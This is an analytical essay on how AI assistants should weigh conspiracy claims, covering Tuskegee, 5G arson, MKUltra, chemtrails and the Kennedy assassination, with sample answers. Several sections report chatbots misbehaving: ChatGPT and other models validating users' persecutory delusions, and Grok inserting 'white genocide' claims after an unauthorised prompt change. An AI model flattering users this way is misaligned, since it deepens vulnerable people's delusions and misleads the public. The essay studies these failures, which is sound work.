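Giving the claim too much credit also does harm. In *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), an article republished by the University of Sydney, experts blame "false balance" in the news for promoting an anti-science agenda. They also acknowledge that nobody knows conclusively where the virus came from, so "COVID conspiracies" is a poor choice of words for the headline.

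### Tuskegee and trust in doctors

The Tuskegee study began in 1932, when the US Public Health Service recruited about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, of whom 399 had syphilis. Doctors told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". The doctors were still withholding penicillin more than twenty years after it became the standard treatment for syphilis.

Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained about the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966. A panel reviewed the study in 1969 and decided that it should continue. It ended only after Buxtun went to the press and the Associated Press published the story in July 1972. The most direct result of ignoring a true accusation is that the harm continues, as it did for those six years. The panel did not doubt the facts, so strictly speaking this was not a false dismissal, but disbelief would have had the same result.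 If an AI assistant in 1970 had told a patient's daughter that the government would never do such a thing, her father might have gone without penicillin.

The Tuskegee study may also have harmed people who were never in it. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the study became public in 1972 and at different distances from Macon County. Afterwards, Black men who lived closer saw doctors less and died sooner, relative to the other groups. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35 per cent of the gap in life expectancy between Black and white men in 1980.

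Other researchers asked people directly and found no such link. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) found that Black adults surveyed in Baltimore trusted medical care less than white adults did, but were no more likely to know about Tuskegee. Knowing about it did not predict distrust. Ralph Katz and colleagues (2008) surveyed people in several cities and found that those who had heard of the Tuskegee study were no less willing to take part in medical research.

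These results conflict less than they seem to. The surveys took place about thirty years after the disclosure, and people can learn distrust from a parent without hearing the reason for it. Many Black Americans also had reasons to distrust doctors that had nothing to do with Tuskegee, so knowing about that one study would be a poor predictor of distrust. But the estimate by Alsan and Wanamaker is reliable only if nothing else changed for Black men near Macon County at about the same time. The disclosure probably did some harm, but the figure of 1.5 years is uncertain.

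Even if the figure is right, it measures the harm done by the conspiracy and its exposure, not by people who denied rumours about it. The link to false dismissal is less direct. Stephen Thomas and Sandra Crouse Quinn reported in 1991 that about a third of the Black churchgoers in one survey thought AIDS was a form of genocide. That belief was false, but Thomas and Quinn advised health workers to discuss Tuskegee openly instead of dismissing such fears. Someone who knows that the government once left Black men untreated has good reason to distrust an assistant that calls all such stories absurd, and may then ignore it when it is right about HIV.

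### Burning masts and a man with a rifle

Endorsing a false conspiracy claim can lead to violence. In early 2020 a rumour spread that 5G phone masts were causing Covid-19 or helping it spread, and that the authorities were hiding this. Radio waves cannot carry a virus, and the disease was also spreading in countries that had no 5G. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that the claims led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America. Britain alone had nearly 80 attacks on masts by early May. One of the masts served a temporary hospital in Birmingham, where patients' families could not visit and depended on phone calls. People also abused and threatened telephone engineers in the street.

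The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson (2020) surveyed 601 people in Britain. Those who believed the rumour tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think violence was justified. The study is correlational, so it can't show that the belief caused the anger. It also doesn't show how many believers would act violently. Presumably very few would, since a great many people heard the rumour and only a small number set fire to a mast.

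In December 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch took a gun into a pizzeria in Washington, D.C., because he believed the "Pizzagate" theory that senior Democrats were trafficking children there. Harris, in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology*, quotes the messages Welch recorded for his children on the way, about a duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Nobody was hurt, and he seems to have been sincere. If the claim had been true and the police had refused to act, many people would have thought him brave. He was wrong about the facts more than about the value of protecting children, which is why a false endorsement can be dangerous even to a well-meaning person.

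Harris mentions harms that never reach the news, such as families that break up because one member is devoted to QAnon. He accepts that a small minority of social media users read and share most of the misinformation, but thinks small numbers can still matter.

He also describes how distrust can cause harm. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, stayed on a Philippine island for almost thirty years after the Second World War because he thought all evidence of its end was fake. His training had taught him to expect forged messages. Searchers left him newspapers and family photographs, and when his brother called to him through a microphone, Onoda decided the enemy had found a good impersonator. An assistant that presented every official account as suspect could have a similar effect on its users, though most of them would have people nearby who could challenge their beliefs.

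### "White genocide" in an answer about baseball

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. The term here means an organised campaign to kill white South Africans, an idea that a South African court had called "clearly imagined" three months earlier. Some of Grok's replies included the claim that its creators had instructed it to accept the idea. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

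The effect of each reply was probably small. A strange paragraph in an answer about baseball is less persuasive than a conversation about someone's own suspicions, and many users noticed that something was wrong. But the replies were public, and the claim had political consequences at the time, because the United States had received its first group of white South African refugees two days earlier. People who had never heard of the theory might have concluded that there was a serious debate about it, though nobody has measured how many did.

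### Agreeing with people who feel persecuted

Someone who says that their neighbours are working with the police to poison them is making a conspiracy claim, but an assistant has no public record to check it against. The assistant usually hears only one side, from a person who may be ill, and training on users' approval makes it more likely to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days, admitting that the update had made the model too agreeable and that the model could validate people's doubts and fuel their anger.

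That August, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, he had spent months telling ChatGPT that people were plotting against him, and it had often agreed. When he said that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him, and it is hard to think of a worse reply. He had a history of mental illness, so we cannot know what he would have done without the chatbot.

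Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight AI models in 16 simulated conversations, each with a user whose delusion grew over 12 messages. Some of the users read personal messages into ordinary events, a delusion that often accompanies feelings of persecution. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the model fully confirmed the delusion, the average score was 0.91. In about 40 per cent of the conversations, the model never suggested getting help or otherwise tried to make the user safer. Results varied widely between models, so developers can evidently reduce the problem.

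In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. An automated system judged that roughly one in 1,300 had serious potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one pattern they describe, Claude emphatically confirmed users' stories of persecution. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential to distort their view of reality.

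Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed with a mathematical model that a chatbot that tends to agree with users can draw even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. In their model, this can happen even if the chatbot says only true things.

A low rate can still mean a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 people. Most of them were presumably ill already, and the estimate does not measure how many the chatbot made worse.

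Reflexive disbelief would be dangerous here too. After the Watergate arrests, Martha Mitchell, whose husband ran Nixon's re-election campaign, said that a guard had held her in a hotel room, pulled the telephone from the wall and had her sedated to stop her from talking to reporters. Nixon's aides told people she was a drunk with mental problems. James McCord, one of the burglars, later supported her account, and psychologists now use "Martha Mitchell effect" for mistaking a true story for a delusion. People who say that someone is following them, or that their employer is building a case against them, are sometimes right.

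### Counting mistakes

The simplest way to compare a cautious assistant with a more credulous one is to count their errors. Suppose people ask about 10,000 conspiracy claims and 2 per cent of them are true, the share an automated fact-checker found among Americans' chosen theories. An assistant that dismisses every claim is wrong about the 200 true ones and right about the 9,800 false ones, so it is right 98 per cent of the time.

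Suppose another assistant examines each claim and recognises 90 per cent of the true ones and 95 per cent of the false ones. It misses 20 true claims and accepts 490 false ones.

| Rule | True claims dismissed | False claims credited | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Examine each claim | 20 | 490 | 510 |

The careful assistant makes more than twice as many errors. It accepts 670 claims as true, but only 180 of them, or 27 per cent, are. False claims are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than there are true claims.

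But the two kinds of error need not be equally bad. Examining each claim avoids 180 false dismissals but adds 490 false endorsements, so it is the better rule if a false dismissal is more than about 2.7 times (490/180) as bad as a false endorsement.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 2 per cent of the claims are true. If 10 per cent were true, the careful assistant would make 550 errors and the dismissive one 1,000. At these rates of recognition, examining each claim produces fewer errors whenever more than about 5.3 per cent of the claims are true. That may well be the case for allegations that a company hid safety data, but it is not for allegations about holograms. Better examination would also reduce errors. In the original example, an assistant that recognised 99 per cent of false claims would credit only 98 of them and make 118 errors in total.

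### When is a claim worth crediting?

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C* the cost of a false endorsement and *D* the cost of a false dismissal. Crediting the claim goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Dismissing it has an expected cost of *pD*. Crediting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pD*, which happens when

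p > C / (C + D).

If both mistakes are equally bad, an assistant should credit a claim that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. That threshold falls to 25 per cent if a false dismissal is three times as bad as a false endorsement. It rises to 90 per cent if a false endorsement is nine times as bad as a false dismissal. The 2.7 in the previous example comes from the same rule. A claim that the careful assistant credits has a 27 per cent chance of being true, and the threshold is 27 per cent when *D* is about 2.7 times *C*.

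The harm from each kind of mistake varies a great deal between claims. Suppose a woman hears that a factory has secretly contaminated her town's wells. If she believes this and it is false, she buys bottled water for a few weeks. If she dismisses it and it is true, her children drink solvent. With *D* at 19 times *C*, the threshold is 5 per cent. The threshold is very high for a man who suspects his mother of poisoning him, at least if he is likely to attack her. A much lower probability would be enough for him to ask a doctor for a blood test, because a needless test does little harm.

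These examples suggest that each action has its own threshold, so a claim's probability can be far above the threshold for one action and far below it for another. If wrongly dismissing a claim of contamination would do serious harm, that is a reason to test the well, but not a reason to think contamination more probable. Generalists and particularists could therefore agree on *p* and still disagree about what to do.

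None of the cases above gives a reliable figure for *C* or *D*. A burnt mast can be priced, but the loss of trust after a false dismissal is hard to measure because it is spread over many people and years. Either kind of mistake also often harms people other than the person who asked. The 5G rumour harmed engineers and hospital patients, and the doctors' secrecy harmed the men in Macon County. So an assistant can't simply let the user choose the threshold when an error would harm other people.

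### More than two answers

An assistant answering a question can say how likely a claim is and why, but the discussion above considers only crediting the claim or dismissing it. That limit fits a jury, which has to give a verdict, and Facebook, which had to decide whether to delete a post.

For the 670 claims that the careful assistant credited, giving a probability scores better than either verdict. A common way to score a forecast is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then square the distance between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. An assistant that calls all 670 claims true gets an average score of 0.73. If it calls them all false, it gets 0.27, and if it gives each a 27 per cent chance of being true, it gets 0.20. Unlike either verdict, the 27 per cent estimate also tells the user that these claims are probably false but much more likely to be true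 than the original 2 per cent.

An uncertain answer also does harm, because it may leave people worried or undecided. Call this harm *H*, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same whether the claim is true or false. An uncertain answer is then better than dismissal when *H* is less than *pD*, and better than endorsement when *H* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *C* and *D* are 10 and *H* is 1, uncertainty is the best answer for any probability between 10 and 90 per cent. The surveyed experts gave a laboratory accident in Wuhan an average probability of about one in five, which is well within that range. The probability of chemtrails is far below it, so it would be wrong to say that nobody can be sure about them.

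The benefit depends on users understanding the answer. Some will take "unlikely but possible" as a hint that the story is true, and others will take it as a polite no. A middle course can also have a stronger effect than it seems to. Facebook put warning labels on content instead of removing it, and Rosen reports that 95 per cent of the time, people who saw the labels did not go on to view the content, so the labels apparently kept many readers away as effectively as removal would have.

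### The same mistake a million times

Suppose a million people ask about the same claim, and any adviser has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If each person asks a different adviser, and the advisers err independently, about 50,000 people get the wrong answer. If everybody asks one assistant that always gives the same answer, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 5 per cent chance that everybody does. The average number of wrong answers is 50,000 in both cases.

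The shared mistake is still worse in most ways that matter. When 50,000 of the million people are wrong, the other 950,000 can correct them, outvote them or serve on a jury with them, but when all million are wrong, nobody among them can do this.

Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, because the same model can answer differently depending on the wording, the conversation so far and chance. Checking the answer with another company's model helps less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a large number of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so if many newspapers wrongly dismissed a claim in 2020, several models could easily repeat the mistake.

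Facebook's fact-checking shows how widely a single judgment can be applied. In April 2020, it put warnings on about 50 million pieces of content based on around 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, or more than 6,000 warnings per article. Its software looked for copies of stories that fact-checkers had already rated false. This deals efficiently with the 5G rumour, but if a fact-checker's article were wrong, the software would apply the mistake just as widely. With Grok, one change to a prompt put "white genocide" into replies all over X.

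A correction can spread in the same way. xAI fixed the prompt and Facebook deleted a line from its list, and neither had to persuade many separate advisers. But a fix changes only later answers. By December 2020, Facebook was also notifying people who had liked or shared Covid-19 posts that it later removed, to tell them what had been false. An assistant's developer could likewise contact users who had received a wrong answer if it had kept the conversations, but it could not reach the people those users had told.

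## How should an assistant answer each kind of claim?

An assistant can usually say in one paragraph how likely a claim is and why. But questions about conspiracies often combine a well-established claim with a doubtful one, so the assistant first has to separate the two.

### MKUltra

A user might ask, "Did the CIA do mind-control experiments on people, and does it still?" By 1975, a presidential commission under Nelson Rockefeller and a Senate committee under Frank Church had established that the CIA gave LSD and other drugs to people without their knowledge. Most of their information came from a 1963 report by the CIA's inspector general.

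More came out in 1977, after a CIA employee answering a freedom of information request found seven boxes of MKUltra's financial records. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records the hearing that followed, where CIA director Stansfield Turner testified that the boxes covered 149 subprojects. Six involved tests on unwitting people. Another 14 definitely used volunteers, and 19 more probably did, though some of those 19 may also have included unwitting people. The papers named 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and three prisons. Most of the people and institutions involved did not know that the CIA was behind the work.

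Whether the CIA ever learned to control minds is a separate question. Kinzer (2026), in *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer*, told a congressional task force that Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, had conceded by 1963 that the program had failed. Some of the history is also unsettled, including the death of Frank Olson, an Army scientist who fell from a New York hotel window in 1953, days after the CIA secretly gave him LSD. Turner said Olson leaped, while Kinzer thinks the evidence suggests it may not have been suicide.

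The second half of the user's question needs more care. Turner said that MKUltra ended in 1964 and that the CIA no longer tested drugs on anyone, willing or not. But a note in the same hearing record describes a successor called MKSEARCH, which received funding from fiscal year 1966 to 1972. Anyone who said in 1970 that the work was continuing under another name would have been right.

Nobody has published comparable evidence about the present. Kinzer asked the task force to consider whether a new MKUltra exists, because neuroscience and artificial intelligence have advanced since the 1960s. Those advances are a reason to investigate, but they aren't evidence that such a program exists.

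People also use the documented story to support claims that go beyond it. In February 2026 the *Daily Mail* reported that CIA files had revealed a blueprint for manipulating Americans through "covert drugging with vaccines". The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that collects declassified documents, traced this to a 1952 memo about Artichoke, an interrogation project that preceded MKUltra. A consultant had suggested researching drugs that could be hidden in food, cola, cigarettes or medical treatments such as vaccinations. The memo is genuine, but it concerns drugging individual prisoners and agents and doesn't discuss real vaccines or whole populations.

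An assistant that rejected every conspiracy theory on sight might say "There is no credible evidence that the CIA experimented with mind control", which denies something the agency has admitted. Most assistants probably know enough about MKUltra to avoid this mistake when a user names it, but they might make it if the user only described what happened to a grandfather in a state hospital.

The CIA did this once, hid it and destroyed the files. A particularist who ignored base rates would get that history right but could easily overestimate the chance that the CIA is doing it again. The history justifies more suspicion of the CIA than of, say, the postal service, but it is the only evidence of a present-day programme and is far too weak to make one as likely as not.

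A better answer would be:

> Yes, the CIA did this. Under a project called MKUltra, which began in 1953, it paid for research on controlling behaviour, and some of its people gave LSD to others without their knowledge. The CIA admitted this to Congress in the 1970s. It had destroyed most of the files in 1973, so nobody knows how many people it harmed. The chemist in charge concluded that the research had failed. A successor project lasted until about 1972. I know of no evidence that anything similar is happening now. I think it's unlikely, but I can't rule it out, because the CIA's denials don't prove much and a small secret project could go unnoticed. Internal documents or testimony from people involved would change my mind.

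### Chemtrails

Another user asks, "Are they spraying us with chemicals from planes?" In a 2016 study, researchers put this claim to 49 experts on aircraft trails and 28 scientists who studied how dust and pollution settle out of the air. Seventy-six of the 77 scientists said they had never come across evidence of a secret spraying programme. The other had found unusually high levels of barium in the air of a remote area.

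The researchers also showed the scientists the evidence that believers post online. All 49 trail experts said that secret spraying was not the simplest explanation of any of the four photographs. The pollution experts looked at laboratory results, including one for aluminium in a pond. The pond sample contained mud, which is naturally full of aluminium, and one website had told readers to scoop up some sediment. Another test, of air in Phoenix, Arizona, seemed alarming only because somebody had compared the results with limits for drinking water.

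The researchers also asked the scientists how confident they were that they would have seen evidence of a programme if there were one, and the answers are more informative than the headcount of 76 to 1. The trail experts' average was 86 per cent and the pollution experts' was 55 per cent. At 86 per cent, a trail expert is about a seventh as likely to have seen nothing if the programme exists as if it does not. We can't multiply that figure by itself 49 times, because the experts read the same journals and could all have missed the same thing. But together with a good physical explanation of the trails, it makes the theory very unlikely.

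American officials have been less consistent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) announced new web pages on the subject in July 2025. EPA's *Information on Contrails from Aircraft*, last updated in July 2026, calls the chemtrail claim inaccurate and says the federal government knows of no trail deliberately formed over the United States to change the weather or climate. But in September, Landymore (2026) reported in *Crowd Cheers as RFK Jr. Says the Government Will Investigate "Chemtrails"* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, had promised a government investigation of chemtrails. His promise reflects what he and the crowd wanted, and is almost no evidence about whether the chemtrail claim is true.

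Cloud seeding is real, and so are proposals to cool the planet with airborne particles. Several American states pay for cloud seeding, and California's water department estimated that its projects increase annual rain and snow by about 4 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against state and federal bans on research into cooling the planet. People can have good reasons to oppose that research without believing that airliners are already spraying particles to cool the planet.

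Rejecting the claim by category gives the right verdict here. But "That is a debunked conspiracy theory" contains no evidence, and Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot is much less persuasive when it argues without evidence. Rejecting by category might also lead an assistant to deny that cloud seeding exists.

A particularist who ignored base rates might list the barium reading, the laboratory tests and Kennedy's promise, set them against the official denials and call for more research. Few particularists would defend this answer, because it also weighs the evidence badly. But an assistant could easily produce it by treating each new photograph as if nobody had explained similar ones before.

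A better answer would be:

> No, the trails are ice. Jet engines give off water vapour, which freezes in the cold air, and if the air is humid the trail can spread and last for hours. If you've noticed more long-lasting trails, you may be right, because there are more flights now and many planes fly higher. People who test soil or pond water do find aluminium, but it is one of the most common elements in ordinary soil. Cloud seeding is real, and scientists have proposed spraying particles to cool the planet, but neither explains the trails you see behind airliners. A secret programme would need chemicals, tanks and crews at a great many airports, and nobody has found them. Independent tests of air taken from inside a trail would be much better evidence than tests of soil.

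The concession about long-lasting trails is deliberate. When asked whether trails persist longer than they did in the early days of air travel, 18 of the 49 experts said yes and 23 said no. An assistant that told the user they were imagining the change would contradict more than a third of the experts.

### The Kennedy assassination

"Was there a conspiracy to kill JFK?" is harder to answer because official inquiries reached different conclusions. In 1964 the Warren Commission concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald fired three shots from the Texas School Book Depository, where he worked, and found no evidence of a conspiracy. Oswald had bought the rifle by mail order under a false name, and experts matched it to bullet fragments from the president's car.

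In 1979, the House committee agreed that Oswald fired the shots that killed Kennedy, but it also concluded that there had probably been a conspiracy. It relied mainly on a police recording from a motorcycle whose microphone had apparently stuck open. Analysts compared faint impulses on the recording with test shots in Dealey Plaza and put the chance that someone had also fired from the grassy knoll at 95 per cent or more. The committee had been preparing to report that it had too little evidence of a conspiracy until this analysis arrived late in its work.

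In 1982 a panel of scientists from the National Research Council rejected the analysis. The supposed shots overlapped with words the sheriff spoke over another police channel about a minute after the assassination, so they could not be the shots that hit Kennedy. Steve Barber, a drummer from Ohio, had first noticed the words while listening to a copy of the recording that came with a magazine. In 2001 the researcher Donald Thomas defended the original analysis, and in 2005 a group that included members of the panel published a rebuttal.

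An assistant that reports only the 1979 conclusion therefore repeats a finding that has lost its main support. Suppose someone gave a second gunman a 5 per cent chance, then raised that to 50 per cent because they thought the recording was 19 times as probable if there was a second gunman than if there wasn't. Once they learned that the sounds came a minute too late, they should have gone back to 5 per cent, rather than settling on something like 30 per cent just because two official bodies disagree.

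The suspicion of a cover-up has better support. The CIA did not tell the Warren Commission about its plots to kill Fidel Castro, and an FBI agent in Dallas destroyed a note that Oswald had left for him. In March 2025, on President Trump's orders, the National Archives released tens of thousands of pages of files. They contained a good deal about the CIA's methods abroad but nothing that identified a second gunman.

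In July 2025 the CIA released papers about George Joannides, an officer who had managed a Cuban exile group whose members clashed with Oswald in New Orleans in 1963. Joannides later served as the CIA's contact with the House committee, which did not know about his earlier job. This is a good reason to think the CIA obstructed the inquiry, but it may have done so to hide embarrassment rather than a role in Kennedy's murder.

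More files may still come out. In May 2026 a former CIA official told Congress that the agency had seized 40 boxes of Kennedy and MKUltra files from the director of national intelligence's office. The National Security Archive reports that both the CIA and that office denied it. Even if he was right, unread files are not evidence for any claim about what they contain.

An assistant following a strict generalist rule would say that Oswald acted alone and that everything else is a conspiracy theory. That answer is probably close to the truth about the shooting, but it leaves out the 1979 finding and the agencies' concealment.

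A particularist who ignored base rates could get lost in the oddities instead. For example, a man opened a black umbrella on a sunny day as the president's car approached, and many people thought he was signalling to a gunman. In 1978 Louie Steven Witt told the House committee that he was the man, and that he had been protesting about the Kennedy family's support for appeasement in the 1930s. He said the umbrella was a reference to Neville Chamberlain. Hardly anyone would have guessed this, and other oddities in the case may have equally strange and innocent explanations that nobody will learn.

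A better answer would be:

> Lee Harvey Oswald almost certainly shot Kennedy. Nobody can prove that he had no help, but there is no good evidence that he did. In 1964 the Warren Commission found no evidence of a conspiracy. A House committee said in 1979 that there probably was one, mainly because of a police recording that seemed to include a shot from a second gunman, but in 1982 a panel of scientists found that those sounds came about a minute after the shooting. The CIA and the FBI did hide things from investigators, including the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro. That is a reason to distrust what they said about themselves, but it doesn't show that either was involved in the murder. The files released in 2025 didn't change this, though a document or reliable testimony connecting a particular person to Oswald's plans would.

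### Two days after a shooting

As an example of an emerging claim, suppose someone shoots a state governor at an outdoor rally on a Tuesday and police arrest a man with a rifle. By Thursday, a video is spreading that seems to show an officer leaving a nearby roof ten minutes before the first shot. A user asks, "Did the police let this happen?"

The video is weaker evidence than it looks, because any successful attack on a guarded politician gets past the guards somehow. Investigators are nearly certain to find a gap in security whether or not anyone planned it, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A recording of a commander ordering the officer off the roof for no apparent reason would be much stronger evidence, because such an order should be rare unless something was wrong.

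Most people who have attacked American presidents since 1900 acted alone, though the two men who tried to kill Harry Truman in 1950 planned it together. Proven cases of police knowingly letting such an attack happen are much rarer. This record gives the claim a low starting probability, though only a rough one, and on Thursday there is very little evidence that could lower it further.

Under a generalist rule, the assistant would say that the gunman acted alone and that talk of police involvement is a conspiracy theory. But nobody knows yet whether he acted alone, and official statements may not settle the question. After bombs killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and the United Nations Security Council named ETA in a resolution the same day. The bombers turned out to be Islamists, so an assistant that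 had treated the resolution as conclusive that evening would have wrongly blamed ETA.

A particularist who ignored base rates might answer that the video raises serious questions and that police involvement cannot be ruled out. Both statements are true, but many people would take them to mean that police involvement is about as likely as not. The officer in the video might also start receiving death threats.

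A better answer would give its own date and time:

> There's no good evidence that the police let this happen, and I think it's unlikely, but it's too early to rule out. As of Thursday at 6 p.m., police say they have arrested a man with a rifle. They haven't given a motive or said whether anyone helped him. A video seems to show an officer leaving a roof about ten minutes before the shooting, but I haven't found confirmation of when it was filmed or why the officer left. Most successful attacks involve some failure of security, usually through poor planning or confusion, so the video doesn't tell us much by itself. The police radio recordings and the written security plan should show whether anyone told the officer to leave, and why. Names you see online may be wrong, because people often accuse the wrong person in the first few days. Some of this may change by tomorrow.

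The assistant has to search for news before it answers. In the experiment after Charlie Kirk's murder, a model that relied on old training data told some people that nobody had killed him. If it can't search, the assistant should say that it has no information about the event.

### The steps

The four answers come from the same procedure:

1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
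2. Check the record for each part, and ask how the sources know what they say.
3. Ask how the claim treats contrary evidence.
4. Say how confident the evidence allows anyone to be.
5. Say what would change the answer.

Splitting the claim helps because a combined claim can't be more probable than its least probable part. Someone may be 99 per cent sure that the CIA ran MKUltra but think there is only a 3 per cent chance that it runs a version of the programme today. They should then give the combined claim at most a 3 per cent chance, however strong the evidence about the 1950s is.

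An assistant that checks the record should also check sources whose conclusions are right. The EPA says that planes which spray chemicals for farming or firefighting are low-flying propeller aircraft. But companies also fight American wildfires with converted jet airliners, including DC-10s, though these too fly low when they release their loads. If an assistant repeated the EPA's sentence, a believer in chemtrails could easily prove the assistant wrong.

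Congress approved $750,000 for Frank Olson's family in 1976, yet the opening statement that the House Oversight Committee published for its June 2026 hearing on MKUltra says the government never formally compensated any victim. The record also keeps changing. At the same hearing, the task force's chair said the CIA was declassifying newly found papers about a forgery programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anna Paulina Luna says CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents* (2026).

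When a claim blames a cover-up for missing or contrary evidence, an assistant should check whether there is any sign of the cover-up apart from the theory's need for one. Missing files alone are not a reason to reject a claim. The CIA destroyed most of MKUltra's records, as testimony and the agency's own admission show. Believers in chemtrails have no such evidence when they say that somebody has bribed or threatened the world's atmospheric scientists.

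Words for confidence are less precise than they seem. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. An assistant can reduce this confusion by giving a rough number when the evidence supports one. For the shooting, a number would be mostly guesswork, so saying "unlikely" and explaining why is better.

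The last step is also a check on the assistant. If it can't name anything that would change its answer, it may be protecting its own view in the way it criticises others for doing. The evidence it names should be something people could find, such as a police radio recording, rather than "proof that the CIA is innocent".

### Where the category belongs

Whether MKUltra's history counts as a conspiracy claim hardly matters, because the CIA's own records and admissions outweigh the category. The category is a reason to doubt chemtrails, but the evidence against them is strong enough on its own to reject the claim.

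The category matters more for whether anyone helped Oswald, where there is little direct evidence, and most for the governor's shooting. Since an assistant relies more on the category when it has less evidence about the case itself, it should choose a narrow one. For the governor's shooting, "attacks on American politicians" is a better guide than "conspiracy theories".

An assistant can call a claim unlikely because similar claims have usually been false, but it should call a claim false or debunked only if it has evidence against the claim itself. That evidence can be general knowledge, as it was with the claim that Democrats created Hurricane Milton. If the assistant knows only that people often make the same kind of claim after shootings, it should say no more than "unlikely", because that fact is about other claims.

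The category can also reasonably affect how hard an assistant checks, provided that it looks for evidence on both sides.

### Does the label matter?

None of the four answers uses the phrase "conspiracy theory". Wood's 2016 experiments suggest that the phrase would not have made them more persuasive. In one, 150 people rated a list of historical and speculative claims, which Wood called "conspiracy theories" for some and "ideas" for others. The label made no significant difference. "Ideas" is a fairly neutral word, so this mostly avoids the problem with Wood's larger experiment. But with only 150 people, it could easily have missed a small effect.

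In 2022 the psychologists Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton asked whether the label "conspiracy theory" causes disbelief or results from it. They found that labelling a claim this way did not make people believe it less, but people were more willing to use the label for claims they already found hard to believe. If that is right, listeners mostly learn from the label what the speaker thinks of the claim.

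The label "conspiracy theory" is a poor choice for an assistant because it probably persuades few people, could be either a verdict or just a description, and may annoy a user who asked sincerely. If a user asks directly, "Is this a conspiracy theory?", the assistant can say whether the claim is true and add that people sometimes use the term for any theory about a plot and sometimes only for a false one.

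### Tone and questions

David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, told The Wall Street Journal about new experiments in which a debunking chatbot was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming version worked no better than the neutral one, and the condescending version worked somewhat less well. When participants thought they were talking to a human expert, condescension did not reduce the effect, but it made them less interested in talking. Rand's team had not yet written up these experiments, so the details could change, but the results so far suggest that an assistant should avoid condescension and does not need to be affirming.

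Rand's example about 9/11 shows how to disagree politely without giving way. People who think explosives brought down the towers often say that jet fuel can't melt steel beams. The assistant can agree with that, because a building can collapse without its steel melting. Rand says that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit), and that the fires burned at such temperatures for an hour or more.

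It also helps not to assume that the user is a believer, since someone who asks about chemtrails may just have seen a video. Dentith points out that many people who repeat a conspiracy theory are only entertaining the idea, and that someone can suspect politicians of hiding something without committing to a particular story.

An assistant could also ask questions instead of giving answers. Meyer, Enders and colleagues tested this with 2,036 Americans in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024). Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they reached a belief, without arguing about whether it is true. The researchers assigned each participant one of three tasks about a conspiracy theory the participant leaned towards. Some talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts. Others wrote down only their reasons, and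 the rest wrote down only their doubts, both without a chatbot.

Belief fell in all three groups, with no statistically significant differences between them, so there was no evidence that the chatbot worked better than a blank text box. Neither method had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or on people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that people in the latter group were simply the most certain.

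A fourth group wrote about their doubts over ordinary food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their beliefs weakened by about as much. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection can also weaken true beliefs, at least for a while. A chatbot that only asked questions could presumably also make someone less sure about MKUltra.

Some of the decline may also come from random variation in people's ratings rather than from reflection. The researchers picked a statement that each person had rated well above the midpoint, then asked for a second rating. Because people's ratings vary a little from one moment to the next, unusually high ones tend to be lower the second time. The experiment had no group that only rated the statement twice, so we can't tell how much of the decline this explains.

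Questions are still useful for finding out what a user means. If someone says, "They're hiding the truth about the shooting," the assistant can ask whether they mean the gunman's motive, the security failure or something else. It should then provide evidence, because people can't learn what is true from doubt alone.

### Do careful answers dignify nonsense?

One objection is that a patient answer about chemtrails makes the theory look respectable. When television news sets one scientist against another, viewers tend to think experts are divided, even if nearly all of them agree. An assistant that discusses pond samples and cloud seeding might give the same impression. On this view, the assistant would do better to say the theory is nonsense and move on.

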